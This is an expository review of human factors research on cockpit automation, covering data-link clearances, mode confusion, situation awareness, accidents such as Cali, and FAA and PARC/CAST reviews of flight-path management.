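The calculation shows that the comments could be right but doesn't prove them. Chandra also asked how often entering an amendment near the airport was a high-workload situation, and the answers suggested that it often was. But in that question Chandra did not ask pilots to compare the aircraft with an older one. A late change of route adds work in any cockpit, and the only direct evidence that the computer increased that work was a handful of comments.

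### Voice, text or a line on the map

If typing was the problem, sending the new route to the aircraft already typed might help. A radio data link between computers on the ground and in the aircraft was about to make this possible. Chandra tested it with six professional 757 and 767 pilots, who had between 300 and 4,200 hours of experience with flight management computers.

Each pilot flew nine simulated trips near Denver, three with each way of delivering clearances. In the voice condition, a controller read out the clearance as usual. In the text condition, the clearance appeared as text on the keypad screen, and the pilot still had to enter the route. In the graphical condition, the same text appeared, but the computer had also loaded the new route and drawn it as a dashed line on the map. The pilot only had to decide whether the route was acceptable, then press one key to agree and another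 to execute it.

With the graphical method, pilots finished the whole change in less time than they took to make just the first urgent entry with voice or text. The difference in total time was highly significant despite the small sample. Pilots did not understand graphical clearances significantly faster, so nearly all the time saved seems to have come from eliminating the typing. Text was no faster than voice and may have been slightly slower.

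Workload on the NASA Task Load Index was also significantly lower with the graphical method. On average, the pilots rated it 9.0 out of ten, and rated text and voice 5.3 each.

The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. The simulated keypad needed two steps where the real one needed one, and some pilots found it so awkward that an experimenter sat beside them to help. They also flew without the second pilot who would normally share the work. Both problems probably made typing look slower than it is in an airliner. But Chandra's comparison of times favored voice in one respect, because timing started only when the controller had finished speaking.

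One clearance in three was deliberately bad. It might send the aircraft through a thunderstorm, for instance, or clear it to Colorado Springs instead of Denver. Chandra used these as a rough test of situation awareness:

| Method | Noticed before accepting | Noticed before the next clearance, in total | Never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Text | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Graphical | 7 | 10 | 4 |

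Pilots using the graphical map had the most early catches of bad clearances but also the most complete misses, 4 in 14 compared with 1 in 15 with voice. Chandra concluded that awareness was comparable in all three conditions. With about 15 bad clearances for each method, the differences could easily be chance, but a real difference could just as easily go undetected. The misses with the map are a concern because the method is meant to let pilots agree to clearances more quickly.

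Typing might help because a pilot who enters a route has to look at each point in it. Some of the pilots in the survey had predicted this, and liked the idea of text because it would make them review the whole clearance before entering it. In the experiment, some pilots always checked a graphical clearance against their charts before accepting it, while others never opened the charts. Bainbridge's worry about removing the routine work that keeps people informed would apply here, even though typing is tedious and comes at a bad moment.

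Pilots might also miss more bad clearances on real flights than in the simulator. Pilots in the survey said they rejected only 5 to 10 percent of clearances, so a crew would receive bad ones far less often than the six pilots near Denver and have less reason to be suspicious.

Voice has other advantages that timing doesn't measure. Pilots overhear the controller's instructions to other aircraft, which helps them picture the traffic and guess what change is coming next. They can also tell from the controller's tone when something is urgent. All six wanted to keep voice as a backup.

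### Why a busy pilot may leave the aid off

Pilots in the experiment also found their own way to reduce the time pressure. When a change was urgent, they entered and executed only the part that mattered immediately, then entered the rest once the aircraft was heading the right way. Interviews confirmed that they did this on purpose, and Chandra revised the task model to treat the first urgent entry as a separate step.

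Sandra Hart, who had helped develop the Task Load Index, made this point more generally at the NASA conference. She argued that people manage their time and effort to get an acceptable result at a comfortable workload, rather than passively turning a task's demands into performance. One way they do this is by declining help.

Kirlik (1993), in *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction*, worked out when it makes sense for an operator not to use an automated aid. An aid such as an autopilot removes some tasks but adds the work of programming it and switching it on and off. Kirlik used a model with three features of the overall task and three of the aid to find the best strategy for an operator who can choose when to use the aid. In some conditions, the best strategy is to leave it off.

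A much simpler calculation, with invented figures, shows why. Suppose that entering and checking a new route takes 75 seconds of a pilot's attention. Once the system is following the route, it saves the pilot 20 seconds of attention per minute compared with dialing in headings. If the route stays unchanged for *T* minutes, then

net saving = (20 × *T*) − 75 seconds

Programming a new route saves the pilot effort only if the route stays unchanged for more than 3.75 minutes. If the controller is likely to change it again in three minutes, programming it is a waste of effort.

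The timing makes the trade-off worse, because the pilot spends the 75 seconds during the rush and saves time later, when there may be less to do. If a second of attention during the rush is worth two seconds later, the break-even point moves out to 7.5 minutes. A pilot who expects to land in six minutes has good reason to stay with the heading dial.

The same calculation explains why Chandra's graphical clearances were attractive. An aid that is quick to engage is worth using even when the workload is heavy. If checking and accepting a ready-made route takes 10 seconds, the pilot breaks even after 30 seconds, or after one minute if attention during the busy period counts double.

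This argument could also explain why Sinaiko's operators overrode the computer most when they were busiest, without assuming that they distrusted it or lacked training. But it shows only that leaving an aid off can be rational, and it depends on the operator having a fair idea of what is coming. Pilots on a descent often can't tell when the next change will arrive. The argument also leaves out errors, which matter if the aid is safer than the pilot's own method or if a hurried pilot is likely to program it wrongly.

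### New monitors in the heart operating room

Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, looked for clumsy automation outside the cockpit, in a hospital that was introducing a computerized monitoring system for heart surgery. The problem might have been specific to cockpits, where pilots have to type in the instructions that controllers give them. The hospital's new system combined a patient's physiological measurements in one computer, and it differed from the old equipment in how it displayed them and how much it did automatically.

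Cook and Woods observed 22 operations on the heart or chest. In most, a machine did the work of the patient's heart and lungs for part of the procedure. They traced step by step how the anesthesia staff used the computer, and found that the computer created new mental and physical work. This work tended to come when demands on the staff were already high, the pattern Wiener had named.

The staff changed the system where they could and changed how they worked to suit it. Cook and Woods call these system tailoring and task tailoring. Chandra's pilots did something very like task tailoring when they entered the urgent part of a clearance first.

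Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) suggest in *Behind Human Error* that designers keep producing such equipment partly because people tend to think of a new computer as a substitute for an old instrument, with the job itself unchanged. In practice, the computer creates new ways of doing the job. For example, when all the data is on a single screen, users can see only a small part of it at a time. Designers also include some features simply because a software tool makes them easy to build, and they may never find out what happens when people use them under pressure.

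The study supports the idea that the problem isn't confined to aviation, and extends it to equipment that mainly displays information and doesn't control anything. But the study covered only one system, which the staff were still learning to use while Cook and Woods watched. Some of the extra work may have come from getting used to new equipment, and observations of this kind can't show how much would have remained a year later.

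### Cali

On the night of December 20, 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was running about two hours late as it approached Cali, Colombia, from the north. The crew had planned to fly past the airport and turn back to land. With the wind calm, the controller asked whether they could land straight ahead on runway 19 instead, and they agreed. Colombia's civil aviation authority later investigated the roughly five minutes that followed.

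When the crew accepted the new runway, they increased the time required for their work and reduced the time available, the two quantities in the time ratio. They had to find a different chart, set up a different approach and lose height quickly, for which they extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend.

The controller also asked them to report passing Tulua, a radio beacon on the way in. But the captain had set the flight management system to fly direct to Cali, and the system had removed the points in between, including Tulua, from the programmed route. The pilots spent some of the little time they had looking for a beacon that was no longer on the route.

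The crew then decided to fly direct to Rozo, a beacon near the runway. Their chart identified it as R, but the computer stored it only under its full name. When one of them entered R, the computer listed several beacons, and the crew accepted the first, Romeo, which was near Bogotá and more than 100 miles away. The autopilot began a wide turn east, away from the valley that led to the airport.

The crew took about a minute to notice and then turned back toward the approach course. Mountains now lay between them and the valley, and they were still descending in the dark. Their map could show the programmed route but not the terrain. A ground proximity warning sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The crew applied full power and pulled up but did not retract the speed brakes, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

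The Colombian investigators faulted the crew for not planning the approach adequately and for continuing it despite signs that they should stop. They also concluded that the crew should have gone back to basic radio navigation once the flight management system became confusing and demanded too much work at a critical time. Kirlik's reasoning leads to the same conclusion, because the system by then required more effort than it saved, and each new entry diverted attention that the crew needed to work out where they were.

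This is about as clear a case of clumsy automation as an accident can provide, but the computer was not the only cause. Haste alone could have led a crew with older instruments into trouble, and the mismatch between the chart and the computer's memory might also have misled a crew with plenty of time. But with more time, the crew would have been more likely to check the new line on the map before executing it.

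The decision to accept the runway is also easy to judge too harshly. *Behind Human Error*, published a year before the crash, warns that knowing the outcome makes the right choice look obvious. Pilots in Chandra's survey accepted at least nine in ten clearances. The wind was calm and the flight was late, so an offer that would save several minutes would have seemed helpful.

### The FAA's 1996 review

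By the time of the Cali crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was already reviewing how crews and automation worked together. The review began after an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994, killing 264 people, when the crew's control inputs and the autopilot's opposed each other. A team of US and European regulators and NASA staff, with university advisers, wrote the resulting FAA report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996).

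The team found that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation, but it also found weaknesses in all the aircraft types it examined, from four manufacturers. Pilots differed over how much automation to use in unusual situations, and whether to turn it on or off. Many said the automation had surprised them, including cases where they lost track of which mode was active. Crews were also sometimes not aware enough of their flight path and nearby terrain, as at Cali.

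The team worked from accident and incident reports, published research and meetings with people in the industry, so it could identify types of problems more easily than it could say how common they were. The causes it listed included mismatches between what the air traffic system required and what the aircraft could readily do, and it did not treat the problems as isolated mistakes by pilots. Wiener's crews had complained of much the same mismatch, which an airline cannot fix by training its pilots harder.

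The FAA team wanted airlines to give pilots clear guidance on when to engage or disengage the autopilot and when to use a mode with more or less authority. The existing rules on human performance for approving new cockpits dealt mainly with workload. The team advised regulators to evaluate as well whether a design was likely to cause errors or reduce the crew's situation awareness.

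## Losing track of what the automation is doing, 1988 to 2008

Some pilots told the FAA's review team that they had lost track of which automation mode was active. A pilot in that position may intervene wrongly or not at all, even with plenty of time and little to do. During the 1990s researchers increasingly described this problem as poor situation awareness. They found large gaps in what people knew about the systems they were supervising, but disagreed about whether "poor situation awareness" explained an error or only described it.

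### Endsley's three levels

Researchers who met in 1993 to discuss situation awareness had no agreed definition of the term. In Gilson and colleagues' volume from the meeting, Lloyd Hitchcock, who worked on air traffic control, reviewed the existing definitions. Some writers used the term to mean a pilot's knowledge of the surroundings, others to mean a skill, and one to mean a "sixth sense".

Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness was more precise. It separates perception, understanding and projection into three levels, and a person can succeed at one level and fail at the next. The Eastern Airlines crew near Miami failed at the first level, and the operators at Three Mile Island failed at the second. A pilot who knows which mode the autopilot is in and what that mode does can still fail at the third, by not anticipating that the autopilot will leave that mode in a few seconds.

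Each level needs a different remedy. A more noticeable altitude alert might have saved the Eastern crew, but another alarm would hardly have helped the operators at Three Mile Island.

Researchers suggested several ways in which automation could weaken awareness and so contribute to the out-of-the-loop problem:

- People monitor less. They may trust the machine too much, or find that watching it is dull.
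- They process information passively, like those of Chandra's pilots who approved ready-made routes without opening their charts.
- They get poorer feedback. Sarter and Woods note that some new cockpits had reduced or removed cues such as moving throttle levers and changes in engine noise.

The complexity of the automation adds to these problems. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, listed complexity separately from the out-of-the-loop problem because people who misunderstand how a system works can misread it even while paying close attention.

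Awareness also takes effort to maintain. Adams and Pew argued in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* that this effort competes with the task for a person's mental resources. If so, a heavy workload can reduce awareness even when every display is clear and the pilot understands the automation perfectly.

### A climb that did not stop at 5,000 feet

Mode confusion occurs when a system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) analyzes a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had abandoned an approach and leveled off at 2,100 feet. The controller then cleared them to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there.

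On this autopilot, the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, for instance at a chosen vertical speed or at whatever rate keeps a chosen airspeed. A separate function, altitude capture, levels the aircraft off at the altitude the pilot has set. If altitude capture is not armed, the aircraft keeps climbing past that altitude.

Near the target altitude, the autopilot changes the pitch mode without a command from the pilot. The new mode levels the aircraft off smoothly. It also disarms altitude capture, because the leveling-off has already begun.

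| Event | Pitch mode afterward | Altitude capture armed? |
|---|---|---|
| The captain sets 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | Yes |
| Passing 4,000 feet, the captain presses the airspeed button | Airspeed | Yes |
| Three seconds later, the autopilot starts to level off | Leveling off | No |
| A tenth of a second later, the captain selects about 4,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | No |

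The captain's last action canceled the leveling-off but did not rearm altitude capture, so the automation was no longer set to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The captain then pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet while a warning sounded repeatedly.

The captain could not have read and acted on an indication that had been on the display for a tenth of a second. The captain had a little more time afterward, since an aircraft climbing at 4,000 feet per minute takes 15 seconds to climb 1,000 feet. During those seconds, the only sign that altitude capture was no longer armed was a blank space where a word had been. The captain saw the problem but misunderstood it. Altitude capture had in fact armed, and the captain had unknowingly canceled the mode that replaced it.

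Rushby and colleagues drew two diagrams to find the source of the confusion. The first represents what a pilot might reasonably believe, with three states: holding an altitude, climbing to a limit and climbing without one. Changing the rate of climb never removes the limit in this version. The second represents the real autopilot, which has an extra state for leveling off, and changing the rate of climb in that state removes the limit.

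A computer program can run every possible sequence of button presses through both diagrams and report where they disagree. It found this trap in a fraction of a second, then found a different one in a version of the design meant to fix the first, and another after a further change. Designers could therefore look for such problems before building anything. However, the results depend on how accurate the first diagram is, and Rushby and colleagues based theirs on what a pilot might plausibly believe, without testing what real pilots believed.

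Other pilots had trouble with the same kind of mode change. Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues*, asked airline pilots which mode changes they found difficult. Pilots of several aircraft types named changes involved in moving to a new altitude and leveling off.

Vakil and Hansman then scored each change by counting the independent paths through its logic. A change that depends on a single yes-or-no condition has two paths. The changes that pilots found difficult had high scores. This suggests that pilots' complaints reflected the complexity of the design, although a change can have complicated logic and still be simple to use.

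In 1990 a mode change that the pilot had not commanded contributed to a fatal crash at Bangalore, India. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Selecting it then also activated a mode that reduced the engines to idle and ignored the programmed altitude limits. With the engines at idle, the aircraft could keep its speed only by descending steeply. The crew discovered the change about ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to prevent the crash. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilot did not expect a mode change and so may not have been watching for one.

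Pilots can also cause a mode error by entering a number in the wrong mode. Sarter and Woods describe an aircraft in which pilots entered either a vertical speed or a descent angle on the same display, and the two looked almost the same. SA Technologies lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, France, as a possible case. The crew may have commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is only about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as intended.

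### Twenty pilots on the way to San Francisco

Accidents show that mode confusion can be dangerous, but they don't show how well most pilots understand their automation. Sarter and Woods tested that understanding in 20 airline pilots, using a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on ordinary flights and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerized cockpits. The other six were about to finish training on the aircraft.

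Each pilot flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor acted as both the second pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer took notes and introduced faults. In quiet periods, the researchers also asked the pilots what the automation would do next, or what they would do if something went wrong.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, setting up a holding pattern or preparing an approach, but more than 14 showed deficiencies on each of seven less familiar tasks.

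One of these involved the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked how the pilot would abort at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle on this aircraft pushes the throttle levers toward takeoff power. A pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or the levers will move forward again.

Sixteen pilots described pulling back the throttles, using reverse thrust and braking, but did not mention the autothrottle. Three of them realized their mistake when the researchers asked whether they would disconnect it. Only four pilots immediately said they would disconnect it, and one of these thought doing so was standard procedure but did not know the reason. Some pilots argued afterward that they could hold the throttles back. That would work, but a pilot who did not expect the throttles to move would have no reason to hold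 them.

Two other tasks came near the end of the flight:

- The researchers asked how to cancel the automatic approach mode if a controller ordered an immediate turn to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three methods, while seven knew none. Six thought that pressing the approach button a second time would work, which it would not.
- The observer switched off the simulated glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its indications disappeared from the main attitude display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display.

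The second result resembles the blank space in the 5,000-foot climb. In both cases, the only warning was that something had disappeared.

Pilots also overestimated their knowledge. They had more difficulties, and more serious ones, than Sarter and Woods had expected from earlier surveys. One pilot told them, "I never knew that I did not know this." A pilot can fly for years without encountering a situation that reveals such a gap. Some pilots could recite a fact about the autothrottle but did not apply it when they needed it.

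The experiment measured what pilots knew and noticed when they had time to think. They had instructions not to hurry, because speed was "not important for our purposes". They would probably have done worse under time pressure, but the experiment did not measure how much worse.

Sarter and Woods chose situations that had caused trouble in earlier surveys and training sessions, and several of the tasks were questions that the pilot answered aloud. The 70 percent figure is therefore not a measure of how often pilots mishandle their aircraft.

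Experience helped pilots avoid some errors. Five of the six pilots in training forgot to engage a mode after entering a new target, nine times in all. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots forgot, once each.

The experienced pilots also matched their choice of mode to the time available. Thirteen of the 14 used the mode control panel, which is quick to use, to join a radio course soon after takeoff. At cruising altitude, 11 of them programmed an unexpected descent into the flight management system because they felt they had time. Kirlik's model would predict much the same behavior.

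Sarter and Woods add that the pilots in training tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the circumstances. Their figures don't support this well, since five of those six used the simpler panel for the descent from cruise and all six used it for a climb near the ground.

### Explaining the surprise afterward

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe later asked a larger group similar questions. They gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of unexpected behavior by automation that was working properly, and asked what had caused the behavior. The results come from 178 usable questionnaires.

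| Surprise | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft overshoots the radio beam leading to the runway | 83% |
| During a level-off, the pilot sets a lower altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing | 49% |
| Just after takeoff, the pilot selects a new heading, but the aircraft does not turn | 48% |
| The pilot correctly enters a new runway, but the aircraft stays on its old heading | 29% |
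| The aircraft misses the altitude limits on a programmed descent | 21% |

The easiest surprise could also happen to a pilot flying by hand, since any aircraft that approaches the beam too fast and at too sharp an angle will overshoot. The next two depend on rules that have no equivalent in manual flight, and the last two on calculations inside the flight management system that the pilot can't see.

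The runway change shows why a crew must watch the aircraft even after entering everything correctly. A new approach can leave a gap between the current route and the start of the new one. If the flight management system does not close the gap, the aircraft continues on its last heading. The same keystrokes leave no gap if the pilot makes the change before a point that both approaches share.

Neither flying hours nor experience with automation predicted how well these professional pilots explained the surprises. Some of them did not currently fly an aircraft that the descriptions applied to, so the percentages may understate their knowledge of their own cockpits. But they answered on paper, without the other demands of a flight, which was probably easier than explaining a surprise in the air.

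The number of modes made the system harder to learn. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes Boeing researchers who wrote in 2004 that a typical airliner might have about 25 modes for controlling thrust, direction and height. Some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode took its target altitudes from the programmed route. A pilot who believed this could read the active mode correctly and still expect the aircraft to level off at the wrong height.

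### Experiments on automation that fails

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment on what happens when automation stops working and a person has to take over, which studies of pilots' knowledge don't show. An expert system, a computer program that makes or recommends decisions using stored rules, helped people with a navigation task and then failed. Endsley and Kiris varied how much control the person had while the system was working.

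People with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of control they had kept strongly influenced how much awareness they lost. In 1983, Bainbridge had argued without this kind of evidence that operators need time to build a working picture of the process.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely reason for the loss of awareness. The result fits this explanation but does not establish that low awareness caused the slow decisions. People who had let the expert system do the work also had less recent practice at deciding for themselves, which could have slowed them even if they understood the situation well.

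Endsley and David Kaber then asked which part of a task matters most. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), they divided a control task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people did the task with these functions split between person and computer in different ways, and the automation failed several times.

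| What the computer did | Effect |
|---|---|
| Carried out the chosen action | The greatest benefit while the automation worked, but poorer recovery when it failed |
| Generated options jointly with the person | Worse performance than when either did this alone |
| Chose among the options | Lower workload and higher situation awareness, but only slightly better performance |

The first result is the simplest form of the out-of-the-loop problem. The division of work that helps most in normal operation is harmful when the automation fails. The best division therefore depends on how often the automation fails and how much damage a slow recovery does.

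The second result may have the same cause as the result in Ephrath's 1980 study, in which checking a computer's advice was extra work. Someone who has to think of options and also consider the computer's may spend longer on the problem without finding a better answer.

The third doesn't fit the simple idea that automation reduces awareness. Letting the computer choose may have freed people to follow what was happening. This is also hard to reconcile with passive processing as a general explanation, because a person who no longer chooses has become more passive in at least one respect. The 1995 and 1999 experiments used different tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But they are a reason to examine how each kind of automation affects awareness, rather than expect the same effect from all of them.

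Kaber's doctoral research also looked at how much of the time people used automation. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* reports an experiment in which 30 people controlled a simulation while watching a gauge. They used five levels of automation, each for anywhere from none to all of the session. The level of automation influenced awareness and performance of the main task more than the share of time it was used, which mainly affected workload and how well people watched the gauge. Switching the automation off for part of the session therefore did little to improve people's awareness in this experiment.

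These laboratory tasks may understate the problem in some ways. Several failures in one session give people good reason to stay alert, whereas a pilot may go for years without a serious one. A short experiment also can't reproduce the gradual loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. But the participants had far less training than pilots, and experts might recover faster. Researchers later combined many such experiments to study how much of a task to automate.

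### Whether "lost awareness" explains an error

By the mid-1990s, "loss of situation awareness" had become a common explanation for accidents. In their foreword, Gilson and colleagues report that both Three Mile Island and the Eastern crash near Miami were attributed to it at the 1993 conference. Yet the plant operators and the flight crew failed in different ways, and using one term for both failures hides the difference that designers most need to know.

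Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted the term as a description of a real problem but warned against treating it as a cause, which can lead to circular reasoning. If an investigator says that a crew flew off course because they had lost situation awareness, and the only evidence for the loss is that they flew off course, the investigator has described the same event twice. Flach called situation awareness, used in this way, a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" that would hold back research.

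Charles Billings of Ohio State University made the same objection at a 1995 conference. In his commentary in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), he wrote that deficient situation awareness "doesn't 'cause' anything". He thought investigators should look instead for problems such as diverted attention, poor decisions or too little time to get the necessary information. On this view, time pressure can cause an accident, and the poor awareness that results from it is part of what investigators have to explain.

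The usage persisted. OGHFA's *Situational Awareness*, a briefing note for aviation staff, states that the absence of situation awareness "causes accidents". It cites Australian research in which human factors contributed to around 70 percent of incidents and accidents, and adds that about 85 percent of incident reports mention a loss of situation awareness. Unless the two figures cover different sets of reports, some reports mention the loss where human factors did not contribute to the incident. Because the term is applied to so many incidents, it does little to distinguish between them.

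In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) extended the criticism to other popular concepts in the field. Their main example was complacency, the idea that people trust automation too much and stop checking it. They argued that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into things researchers can measure. They also argued that no evidence could prove these concepts wrong and that people applied them too widely.

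Dekker and Hollnagel recommended that researchers shift their focus from inferred states of mind to characteristics of performance. For example, calling Wiener and Curry's copilots "complacent" after months on an automated jet gives little information about what they had stopped doing. A researcher could instead count how often they looked at the instruments or noticed a wrong altitude.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness, workload and trust in automation as concepts supported by many experiments. Researchers could measure all three through behavior, physical signs such as heart rate, and people's own ratings, and could supplement these measures with computer models. Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that the concepts were distinct from performance and that evidence could disprove claims about them.

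The experiments that measured awareness separately from performance support this defense. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, awareness rose when the computer chose among the options, but performance hardly improved. If awareness were only another name for performance, the two should have changed together. Endsley and Kiris also found a link between low awareness and slow decisions, and the absence of one would have counted against the theory.

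But that defense doesn't apply to most accident reports. A researcher using SAGAT can stop a simulation and question the pilot before anything goes wrong, while an investigator usually has to work backward from a crash. Sometimes other evidence of what the crew believed survives, such as the captain's "Oops, it didn't arm", which shows a specific mistaken belief independently of the altitude error. Without such evidence, Flach's objection still holds, even for Endsley's three levels if the investigator guesses from the outcome which one failed.

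The concept is also useful for deciding what a cockpit needs to show. Richard Pew, writing in Garland and Endsley's volume, distinguishes three standards:

- Ideal awareness is what an expert would want the crew to know, given unlimited time and perhaps hindsight.
- Achievable awareness is the part of this that a capable person could get from well-designed sources of information.
- Actual awareness is what the crew knew.

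Closing a gap between ideal and achievable awareness requires different equipment. Pew saw a gap between achievable and actual awareness mainly as an opportunity for training, but Billings thought that badly presented information could cause it too. In the 5,000-foot climb, the crew could in principle have learned from the blank display that altitude capture was no longer armed. Training might teach pilots to look for the blank, and a designer could replace it with an explicit warning that the aircraft has no altitude at which to stop climbing.

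## Procedures that move work out of busy periods, 1981 to 2026

An airline can't easily redesign the cockpits it has already bought, but it can change how its pilots schedule and divide their work. A crew can do a task early or share it between two people, and a regulator or airline can forbid the task at critical times. These methods reduce the time that work requires during busy periods. The crew can also refuse or delay a demand, which increases the time available.

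### Doing work early

Flight crews already enter their route at the gate. The heart-surgery staff whom Cook and Woods observed developed a similar routine for their new monitoring computer, although no designer had planned it. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes how technicians connected and labeled the sensors, set them to zero and arranged the screen before anesthesia preparations began.

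Doing work early helps only if the plan doesn't change afterwards. PARC/CAST (2013), a joint working group of regulators, industry and researchers that reviewed flight path management for the FAA, heard that some crews received their departure clearance more than 40 minutes before leaving the gate, while others received it just before. Some airlines let crews program the departure they expected. This left more time for checking, but a crew might not notice that the actual clearance was different. Other airlines made crews wait for the clearance, so they could have to rush to enter and check the departure.

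A late change can undo careful preparation. Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) includes a report from an Airbus A320 crew who had entered their takeoff data, then switched runways. While updating the entries, the first officer accidentally changed the setting for the flaps, the wing panels that add lift at low speed. The captain questioned the setting, but the first officer glanced at the data and confirmed it, and they took off with the wrong flap setting. The captain reported having "simply watched the data being loaded, thinking that I was verifying it".

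### Forbidding work at critical times

In 1981 the FAA introduced what pilots call the sterile cockpit rule. During critical phases of flight, airline crews may perform only the duties required for the safe operation of the aircraft. These phases are taxiing, takeoff, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. The rule forbids, for example, ordering galley supplies, pointing out sights to passengers, eating meals and nonessential conversation. Airlines may not require crews to perform any other duties during these phases.

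This rule covers the last ten minutes of a flight that descends to a sea-level airport at an average of 1,000 feet per minute. It still allows the crew to program a new runway, because that is part of flying the aircraft. Chandra noted that by 1989 some airlines had prohibited reprogramming at low altitude.

Under such a ban, a crew at 8,000 feet who are given a new runway must use the dials on the mode control panel. Kirlik's reasoning would often support using the dials so close to landing. But the map may still show the route to the old runway, and the pilots must work out each turn and descent themselves.

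A ban also depends on people obeying it. In February 2009, the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 talked about matters unrelated to the flight while below 10,000 feet on the descent toward Buffalo, New York. Later in the approach, neither pilot noticed their airspeed fall by 50 knots in 22 seconds. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. US investigators listed the breach of the sterile cockpit rule as a contributing factor, although a crew that followed the rule might still have missed the loss of airspeed.

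### Dividing the work

Airlines call the pilot who controls the flight path the "pilot flying" and the other the "pilot monitoring". When a route changes, the pilot monitoring usually types in the new route so that the pilot flying can keep watching the aircraft.

But many of the steps are checks that both pilots must make. The Flight Safety Foundation guide breaks down a simple change of heading with the autopilot on. The pilot monitoring reads back the clearance, and the pilot flying turns the heading dial and selects the mode. Both pilots then check that the heading is correct, that the right mode is active and that the aircraft is turning.

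These shared checks can easily lapse when one pilot is typing. In a March 2013 report, a wide-body airliner was descending to an assigned altitude of 1,800 meters, with 1,000 to 2,000 feet to go, when the controller changed the runway. The captain looked down to enter the new approach and then to find the chart on an electronic tablet. The first officer, flying by hand, descended below 1,800 meters before correcting. The crew had divided the tasks in the usual way, but nobody was checking the first officer's flying while the captain was busy.

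### Refusing or delaying the demand

A crew that can't safely carry out a clearance in time can tell the controller "unable". They can also slow down, ask for headings that lengthen their path, or ask to enter a holding pattern, an oval course that an aircraft flies while waiting.

In the first runway example, the time ratio was 150 ÷ 120, or 1.25. One circuit of a standard holding pattern adds about four minutes to the time available. Even if setting up the pattern adds 40 seconds of work, the ratio falls to 190 ÷ 360, or about 0.53. The flight arrives later and burns more fuel, and the controller has to fit the delayed aircraft among the others.

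Switching to simpler automation shortens a task instead of moving it to a quieter period. Dialing in a heading takes seconds, but the workload may rise again afterward. PARC/CAST found that crews regularly switched to basic modes, such as vertical speed, to meet clearances that the flight management system couldn't easily handle. They then had to keep monitoring and recalculating the descent.

Some airlines told crews to turn off all the automation if it confused them. PARC/CAST considered this too simple, because in some aircraft it may be better to disconnect the autopilot but leave automatic control of engine power on. Rosenkrans (2014) also notes in *Automation Vulnerabilities*, a magazine article about the review, that even a partial return to manual flying could cause problems.

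### The 2013 review of flight path management

PARC/CAST's review updated the FAA's 1996 report and used several kinds of evidence:

- 734 incident reports that pilots and air traffic staff had submitted between 2001 and 2007
- investigators' reports on 26 accidents and 20 major incidents
- results from 9,155 ordinary flights on which trained observers had sat in the cockpit
- interviews with 11 aircraft operators, six manufacturers and a training organization.

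The working group coded each accident and incident for the problems that its report described. An accident could have several.

| Problem | Share of the 26 accidents |
|---|---|
| Poor coordination between the pilots | Over 60% |
| Pilots out of the control loop and unprepared to take over | Over 50% |
| Errors in selecting a mode | 27% |
| Communication errors with people outside the cockpit | Over 25% |
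| Task management made more difficult | Almost 20% |

Difficulty managing tasks was also a factor in about a third of the major incidents. Pilots described long periods with very little to do, but also said automation could add work when a route or runway changed or something failed. High workload and time pressure were common in the incident reports. Wiener's crews had described much the same pattern more than 20 years earlier.

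Most airlines did not explicitly teach pilots how to manage competing tasks. Overloaded crews decided for themselves which tasks to drop, and sometimes nobody monitored the flight path.

Programming errors were the most common problem with pilots' inputs in the incident reports. In many cases the aircraft strayed sideways from its cleared route because it was accurately following the wrong one. Better training might help. In a Boeing survey cited by PARC/CAST, 61 percent of pilots recalled repeated difficulty with flight management tasks during their first six months on their current aircraft, and only 25 percent said they had been adequately prepared. But the working group doubted that training alone could solve the problem, because the errors occurred across age groups and cultures.

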